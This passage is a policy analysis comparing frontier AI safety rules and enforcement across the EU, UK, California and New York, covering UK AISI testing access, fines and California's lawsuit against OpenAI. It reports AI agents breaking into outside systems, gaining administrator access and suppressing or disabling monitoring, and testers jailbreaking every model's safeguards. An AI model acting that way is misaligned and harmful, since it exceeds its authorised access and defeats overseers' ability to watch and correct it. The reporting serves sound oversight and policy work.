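The promise not to proceed is much harder to check, because outsiders seldom know how close a model came to a threshold. Developers questioned by a House of Commons committee in 2026 said they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees told the committee about commercial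 pressure, and about contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. That testimony is a reason not to rely on a company's own account, though it doesn't prove that any signatory broke its promise.

According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The Seoul text calls for this kind of decision, although delaying a model to improve safeguards is not the same as abandoning one because its risks are intolerable.

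### Which promises became law elsewhere?

| Seoul promise | The Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary only if necessary | Large developers must publish one |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable risk tiers and justify them | Describe how the developer sets thresholds |
| Keep risks below the thresholds | Use safeguards that make the risks acceptable | Describe how the developer applies mitigations |
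| Do not develop or deploy if that fails | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No explicit duty |
| Assign responsibility and resources | Do so at every level of the company | Describe the internal practices that ensure the framework is carried out |
| Be open about implementation | Send the AI Office a Model Report | Publish a transparency report for each new model |

California and New York wrote the Seoul promise to publish into law, but not the one to stop. The Code includes a rule on stopping but requires less of the paperwork to be public. New York dropped a release ban from its June 2025 bill, and even that ban was narrower than the Seoul promise to stop, which also covers development.

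A large developer can still make its Seoul commitment binding by copying it into its state framework, which it must then follow. Signing the commitment does not create that duty by itself.

### What can the AI Security Institute do?

The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its task is to test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, so that ministers don't have to rely on the companies' own assessments. The minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that it has more than 100 technical specialists. They come from the intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026).

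The institute is also well funded. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV. That implies about $80 million a year for UK AISI. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

By February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, in some cases well beyond what a customer would get. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the institute on strengthening safeguards, and Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that developers had given the institute deep access to their systems.

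The institute has no power to compel developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report that followed the hearings with developers, concludes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it new models before release, information about incidents, or action when its assessment differs from the company's. If UK AISI found a serious flaw in Cedar's model the day before launch, it could warn Cedar and the security services, but it could not postpone the launch.

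### What the tests show

When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, it allowed only one body outside the United States, UK AISI, to assess the model's safety. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Neither California's nor New York's law would have produced that warning, because a transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and the developer writes it.

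The institute can also compare models from different companies. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In parts of chemistry and biology, the models far surpassed experts with doctorates. Testers could still get past every model's safeguards with jailbreaks, techniques that make a model ignore its restrictions, but doing so took about 40 times as long as it once had.

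Safeguards against jailbreaks had improved a great deal, but none was secure. Both findings are useful, and they would be difficult to learn from the companies' transparency reports, because each company chooses its own tests and needs only to summarise them. The Star reported that by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Such a gap doesn't necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, because the company may not have treated it as intolerable in its framework.

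A British test can also matter under the other regimes. In the earlier example, Cedar's testers found its model solved 36 of 100 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 40. Suppose UK AISI tries the same tasks with better tools and the model solves 44. Cedar could lawfully ignore that result in the UK. But as a signatory to the Code, it would have to reconsider whether the model had reached the next risk tier. In California and New York, it could hardly claim to have acted reasonably if it then told the public the model was below the threshold. The result can have these effects only if it reaches the other regulators, and UK AISI has no duty to send it to them.

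### The models the institute did not get

UK AISI's pre-release access to models became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' account that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

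Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The report followed the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed American official says this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

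Read literally, that policy only puts British testers second, but this may leave them no time to test before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an American executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order also envisages the US government seeing the models before any other trusted partner. If American officials used all 30 days and the developer launched the next day, UK AISI could begin testing only after the public had the model.

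On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious, noting that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely and that the announcement did not name every model under test. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

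### Plans for legislation

The government's update to Parliament on 7 September included no frontier AI bill. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were already considering narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

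They have since concentrated on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 12 October, the government said it would consider using the bill and related rules to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers" and that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services (quoted in ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

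A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Commentators disagree about how far it reaches. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

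Both could be right if the powers are wide but can be used only after an incident. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government's stated aim is to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, which is closer to Miller's account. The government plans a consultation and secondary legislation, so much of the detail isn't settled. Miller adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

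On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of guaranteed access to models, independent checks on safety claims, incident reporting, powers to stop a release and adequate protection for whistleblowers. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause risky training and prohibit a release.

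Copying California's SB 53 would fill only a few of those gaps. The UK would get incident reports, though not reports of near misses, and some protection for whistleblowers. It would still lack a right to test models, independent verification and a power to halt a release. The committee's proposal is therefore closer to the EU's approach, and its powers over training resemble those in the vetoed SB 1047 more than anything California has enacted.

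The government has not accepted the proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) commits the government to passing the cyber bill but does not mention a frontier AI bill. For now, Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help in evaluating their models.

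### Goodwill or legal powers?

The best argument for the British approach is that it produces better evidence. UK AISI's staff can attack a model themselves, whereas Cal OES has to rely on the developer's summary. Companies may also show more to an institute that can't fine them. A developer that expected every weakness it revealed to be used in a lawsuit would probably let its lawyers decide what testers could see.

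Supporters can also point out that regulation may delay access to useful models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap between the UK and the EU may partly reflect EU regulation. But the UK has no frontier safety law, so some of the delay must have other causes.

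Relying on goodwill works less well when a developer, or its government, has a reason to refuse access. UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 through no fault of its own, and ministers had no legal means of restoring it. A voluntary system is also likely to work worst for the companies that most need checking, since careless developers have more to hide. UK AISI also has some reason to soften its criticism of current models because it needs developers' permission to test future ones, although its published findings on Mythos and on jailbreaks suggest that it has not done so to date.

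A statute would not have solved every problem either. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so Parliament's main leverage would be to make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British release to attach a condition to. Such a law would have more effect on models that companies want to sell to British customers, including GPT-6 and most versions of Claude. For open-weight models, the condition would have to apply before publication. Once anyone can download the weights, the institute can test the model without permission, but nobody can reliably recall it.

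The committee's proposal to separate the tester from the regulator is the most promising answer. UK AISI could go on working closely with developers that cooperate, and the regulator could use legal powers against those that don't. Developers would be less candid if UK AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, so Parliament would have to decide which findings the institute must share. These should include any finding that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, even if sharing it makes a developer more guarded next time.

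## Who enforces the rules, and what can a breach cost?

A breach could cost a large developer hundreds of times more in the EU than in California or New York. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. From January, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The UK has no equivalent fines because it places no statutory duties on frontier developers.

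California's enforcement has gone further than these maximum fines suggest. Its Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on older laws that carry smaller fines than SB 53 but let a court order the company to change how it operates.

| | EU | California | New York, from January | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | AI Office | Cal OES; the Attorney General also receives reports from employees | DIGIT | UK AISI, if a developer volunteers information |
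| Who investigates? | The Commission, mainly through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for missing or false disclosure statements | Nobody has this specific task |
| Who can sue or fine? | The Commission fines directly | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court; DIGIT, after a hearing, for disclosure statements | Nobody |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | None |
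| Can anyone stop a model? | The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a refusal | SB 53 gives no such power, but a court might use other laws | A large developer may not operate without a disclosure statement | No |

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can fine a developer without suing it first. It investigates, tells the developer what it has found, hears the developer's answer and decides. The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

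An investigation would normally start with a request for information from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 91* page outlines this process. If the AI Office doubted that Cedar's model solved only 36 of 100 hacking tasks, the Commission could ask for the test logs, the tools the testers used and any earlier attempts that Cedar left out of its Model Report.

The Commission sent information requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine companies for inadequate answers. If Cedar sent only the test runs that made its model look safe, the Commission could fine it for the incomplete answer, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach, so the August requests are weak evidence of how strict it will be.

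If documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model. Under its 2026 regulation on these procedures, it may appoint independent experts to do the work. It may also request access through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or through other technical means, including source code. UK AISI needs the developer's permission for this kind of access, and neither state law gives any official a right to it.

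Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can't switch a model off itself, so it relies on the developer to act and on the threat of a fine if the developer refuses. If Cedar offered to add safeguards, the Commission could also make that offer binding and close the case.

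The text of Article 101 reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's relevant provisions;
- failing to answer an information request, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

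The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A company that ran careful tests and still missed a dangerous ability could argue that neither applies. That argument would be much harder to make if the company had ignored a warning from an external evaluator.

The Commission sets the fine according to how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and must take account of commitments made under a code of practice. A signatory that followed the Code in good faith therefore has some reason to expect a smaller fine than a non-signatory that ignored the same risk, though how much smaller is still unknown.

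### California

In California, Cal OES receives and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it fine a developer or demand the evidence behind a report. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalty, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The Attorney General can sue when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework.

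The penalty under California's SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the reduction among the amendments that narrowed the bill. New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million, from $10 million in its June 2025 bill.

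This division means that the enforcer has to learn of a breach before it can act. If Cedar sent Cal OES a late and evasive incident report, Cal OES couldn't penalise Cedar. It could tell the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. New York's DIGIT must at least consider passing reports on.

SB 53's penalty section allows only financial penalties. It doesn't authorise a court to order a developer to finish its tests or take down a model. To seek such an order, the Attorney General would need another law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices.

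That law may also close part of the gap for small developers. Birch has duties under SB 53 but can't be fined under it, because the penalty section covers only large developers. If Birch failed to report a critical safety incident, the Attorney General could argue that breaking SB 53 was an unlawful business practice. Birch could reply that the legislature deliberately exempted small developers from fines and that the state shouldn't get around that choice. Both arguments are reasonable, and the law's text doesn't settle which should win.

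Attorney General Rob Bonta prepared for a larger workload soon after Newsom signed SB 53. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office needs its own expertise because Cal OES is an emergency agency, and SB 53 doesn't make it responsible for deciding whether a developer broke the law.

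### New York

New York has two kinds of penalty, one of which comes through lawsuits by the Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer over the same four failures as in California, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the amount depends on severity. The New York State Senate text rules out private lawsuits for breaches of the Act but does not affect other legal rights. A person injured by a model could still sue its developer under ordinary law, and the developer could argue that someone else caused the injury.

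DIGIT can impose the other kind of penalty itself, after notice and a hearing. According to the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, it can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. Cedar would owe $90,000 for filing 90 days late and $365,000 for filing a full year late, which might be less than it pays its lawyers to prepare the statement.

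If Cedar ignores the register, it may face more than the daily charge. The Attorney General can also sue a large developer that fails to "transmit" a document the Act requires, and a disclosure statement filed with DIGIT probably counts as one. If so, Cedar could also owe up to $1 million. The state might also ask a court to enforce the Act's ban on operating without a current statement. The Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

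The Act is unclear on two points here. The daily penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since nobody else has to file a statement. The Act also lets DIGIT charge a company that hasn't paid its share of the costs "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That might mean the company pays only what it already owes, so paying late costs nothing extra, or that it pays that amount twice. DIGIT should clarify which before it sends the first bills.

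### Who faces which fines?

The three hypothetical developers illustrate how uneven the penalties are. The EU figures use the maximum fine under Article 101 and assume one dollar equals one euro.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Largest EU fine | €150 million | €15 million | €150 million |
| California, SB 53 | No duties | Duties, but no fine | $1 million per violation |
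| New York, RAISE Act | No duties | Duties, but no fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |

Birch faces no penalties in California or New York under their frontier laws, but the EU could fine it up to 15% of its annual revenue. The EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so the smallest developers face the highest maximum as a share of revenue. The Commission would have to keep the fine proportionate, and it would need a very good reason to fine a company like Birch close to the maximum.

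### A firm with €30 billion in turnover

The EU ceiling is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, that is €900 million. Turnover means all of the company's sales, not its profit or what it earned from the model in question.

Such a company takes in €900 million, the EU's ceiling, in about eleven days. It takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, in less than 18 minutes, and $3 million in less than an hour. To match the EU's ceiling, California would have to prove about 900 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each.

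Neither state law defines what counts as a single violation. If a developer left four required assessments out of a transparency report, a court might count one defective report or four missing assessments. If it went 300 days without publishing a framework, a court might count one failure or treat every day as a new one. New York's text also doesn't specify whether the higher rate applies to the second violation in a single case or only after an earlier judgment. The answers could change a fine by a factor of ten or more, but probably not by a factor of 900.

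### Why a higher ceiling may not deter

A company deciding whether to break a rule would weigh what it could gain against the likely penalty. That penalty depends on the maximum fine, how likely the authorities are to discover the breach, whether they would bring a case and win it, and how much of the maximum they would get.

Cedar's decision to stop its outside testing after 15 working days, instead of the 20 it had promised, lets it launch a week earlier. If the new model earns $2 million a day, that week is worth $14 million. California and New York could each fine Cedar up to $1 million for a first violation. Even if both states were certain to catch the breach and obtain the maximum fine, Cedar would still gain $12 million.

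The EU could fine Cedar up to roughly $150 million. Suppose Cedar's lawyers think there is a 5% chance that the Commission will discover the shortcut and prove an infringement, and that the fine would then be $40 million. The expected cost is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, so Cedar would still gain by breaking its promise. Raising the maximum fine wouldn't help, because the lawyers already expect a fine well below it. If better supervision raised the chance of a fine to 50%, the expected cost would be $20 million, and Cedar would lose money by taking the shortcut.

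These figures are invented, and few executives would decide by this calculation alone. Still, the example shows why a regulator's staff and access to evidence may matter more than the size of the fine in its statute. It also leaves out costs that could be larger than any fine. If an authority made Cedar withdraw its model for 30 days, Cedar would lose $60 million in sales. It might also lose customers who rely on the model, or employees who joined because of its safety promises.

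The Commission's case would also be much harder to prove than a state's. Under the state laws, the Attorney General would only have to show that Cedar promised 20 days of testing and did 15. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention 20 days, so the Commission would have to show that the shorter test left Cedar's assessment of systemic risk inadequate. That would require technical evidence and leave more room for argument. However, Cedar would pay a much smaller penalty if it lost the state case.

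### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has made the clearest public accusation that a developer broke SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 14 September 2026).

The allegation rests on documents that OpenAI published. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models, OpenAI's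 public accounts of their testing, assign no tiers and have no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

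That reply is only partly convincing. A company can't satisfy SB 53 by following a policy other than the one it published to comply, unless the two together form its framework. OpenAI could perhaps argue that they do, and that the cyber rating in one serves the same purpose as a cyber tier in the other. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, the argument doesn't cover that risk, which OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated in July.

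OpenAI might instead have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework but raise another, because a large developer's transparency report must summarise the results of the assessments made under its framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the Attorney General could find out by asking OpenAI.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $3 million. If it instead counted each missing tier, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. If New York's rates had applied, with the higher rate starting at the second violation, the maximums would have been $7 million and $34 million.

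Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had made a similar claim against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the company's Preparedness Framework. California officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating.

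If ambiguity is a good defence, developers have another reason to write vague frameworks. Courts could discourage this by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. But no court has yet had to interpret a frontier AI framework.

Both episodes support one of the arguments for publication, because an outsider with no special access compared what a company promised with what it released and found a discrepancy that officials could follow up. But the Midas Project can't sue for the penalty and depends on the Attorney General to do so. Nothing made public so far shows that he has acted on either allegation.

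### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a community or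 a considerable number of people.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The requested penalty is consistent with that, since the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, not the $1 million available under SB 53. The complaint could still cite SB 53 as one of the laws that made OpenAI's conduct "unlawful", because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. The news accounts don't report that the complaint does this, or explain why the state chose these claims.

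The choice of a nuisance claim makes sense anyway. California had already said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it would have had difficulty suing OpenAI for failing to report it. SB 53 also contains no general duty to test models safely. The state would have needed to find a commitment in OpenAI's framework that the tests violated, whereas a nuisance claim lets it challenge the testing itself.

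The older laws also offer stronger remedies, none of which appear in SB 53's penalty section. According to IBTimes UK, California wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). At a press conference reported by Reuters, Bonta said he wanted a court to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely.

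The fines alone might be small. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both named defendants $2,500 for each, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who saw one. An order to change its testing would probably cost OpenAI more than $400,000.

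Besides the Hugging Face hack, Bonta's complaint describes agents that reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited an OpenAI report from early October, which found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

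That last finding is closer to what SB 53 covers than the break-in was. Deception by a model can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If these agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES, but the public can't check whether it did.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta's office disputes that last point and told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other incidents (*California sues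 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

Those questions followed an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, which the Los Angeles Times dates to September and IBTimes UK to October. The disagreement over answers shows that the states are in a weaker position than the Commission, which could fine a company for an incomplete answer to an information request. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent, so state investigators have to rely on their general powers and go to court if a company resists.

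Pusateri's point about OpenAI being singled out has some merit, since other laboratories have disclosed break-ins by their own agents. But it works better as an argument against suing only OpenAI than as a defence of OpenAI's testing. No court has ruled on either of the state's claims.

In August, 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that state attorneys general have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws in AI cases. That approach works for states without a frontier AI law, including most of the 15, and California's suit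 shows that even a state with one may prefer to use older laws.

### New York gets ready

New York has created more administrative machinery for its law than California has, but it can't use most of it until January. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT in early 2026. WRFA reports that its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the Deputy Director for the RAISE Act, and that more staff would join in the following weeks and months. In the meantime, Department of Financial Services staff who already worked on technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were preparing for the law. They have since opened the portal where companies like OpenAI and Anthropic must register.

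The department is a sensible home for the office in that it already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to collecting confidential filings and charging companies for oversight. But it has less obvious experience of judging whether a language model could help someone make a virus.

The state hopes to get that expertise from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a public university. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and has $55 million in donations and capital. That is about five times the unconfirmed $10.4 million annual budget for the state's own work on the Act, though a single endowment isn't directly comparable to an annual budget.

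Funding won't give the centre access to models, because the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let DIGIT or a university test them. Its researchers will have to use products on public sale or ask for permission, as UK AISI does. They could still help DIGIT assess the frameworks, for example by pointing out that a developer's threshold for biological risk is far too high, or that its account of a test doesn't support its conclusion.

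On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI, Attorney General James announced the unit that will lead enforcement of the Act. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit sits in her office's Economic Justice Division, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also develop policy proposals and give technical advice on other investigations, including scam and data privacy cases. The Legal 500 reports that James was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November and that it appears to be the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI.

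The unit won't depend on the RAISE Act alone. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists other laws that James has said she may use, including New York's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking. If an agent broke into a New York company and stole customers' data without injuring anyone, the incident might not be reportable under the RAISE Act, but James could investigate it under these other laws.

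She has also asked AI workers to send her evidence of dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Their reports could provide some of the information the Act doesn't collect, but the request is awkward because the Act gives those workers no special protection.

### Do the enforcers undo the likeness of the texts?

The difference between California's and New York's fines is too small to matter much to a rich developer, but the difference in supervision could matter more. In New York, a specialist office will read the filings, a university centre will help it judge frameworks, and the same Act lets the office write further rules. In California, the filings go to an emergency agency with no duty to judge them. The same sentence in Cedar's framework could therefore be read carefully in New York but go unexamined in California until something went wrong.

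So far, however, California has done more than New York, despite having less enforcement capacity. The Hugging Face case fell within its borders, and its Attorney General was willing to bring the case and had a broad law to bring it under. That could change quickly, because voters elect the attorneys general of both states and a successor may have other priorities. According to The Legal 500, thirteen states will get a new attorney general in January 2027. The AI Office is less exposed to elections, but the Commission may come under pressure from governments that want to attract AI companies or avoid a dispute with the US government.

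The EU differs from California and New York more in enforcement than in the text of its rules. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine a company for obstructing it, whereas the states mostly rely on what developers publish and what employees tell them. Yet a developer can break a state law by departing from its own framework, and anyone who reads the published documents may notice. A company that worries about embarrassment as well as money might reasonably fear a state's smaller fine more than the EU's, if the state's fine is more likely.

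The suit against OpenAI could also make the rules less alike, even if no statute changes. If Bonta wins the order he wants, OpenAI will have a legal duty to test its models safely, and a judge will decide what that duty requires. SB 53 imposes no such duty on Anthropic, Google or any other developer, and New York copied its text from SB 53.

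## What have developers actually written to comply?

OpenAI uses one public document for both California and the EU, and Anthropic has one for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The regimes are therefore compatible enough that a large developer can make its public promises in one document. Where these documents go beyond state law, they usually draw on the EU Code, but they tend to be much vaguer than the Code about how the company will test its models.

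### Five developers' documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic did not name the other requirements the framework serves. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document and released a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

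OpenAI took longer, announcing its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). In California, this document is the framework that SB 53 requires, but in the EU it is only the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI prepared under the Code. OpenAI also kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond the law.

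xAI changed its approach the most. In August 2025, xAI (2025) had a policy covering two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. On 30 December, xAI (2025) issued a new version with the same two categories and a statement that it complied with SB 53. The next version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It adopts the Code's four main risks and cites the Code in its footnotes, but doesn't mention SB 53.

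The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers three kinds of misuse, AI that automates AI research and, on an exploratory basis, models with the wrong goals. The framework dates from 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) attributes the framework's new section on loss of control to the growing autonomy of the company's models, not to any law.

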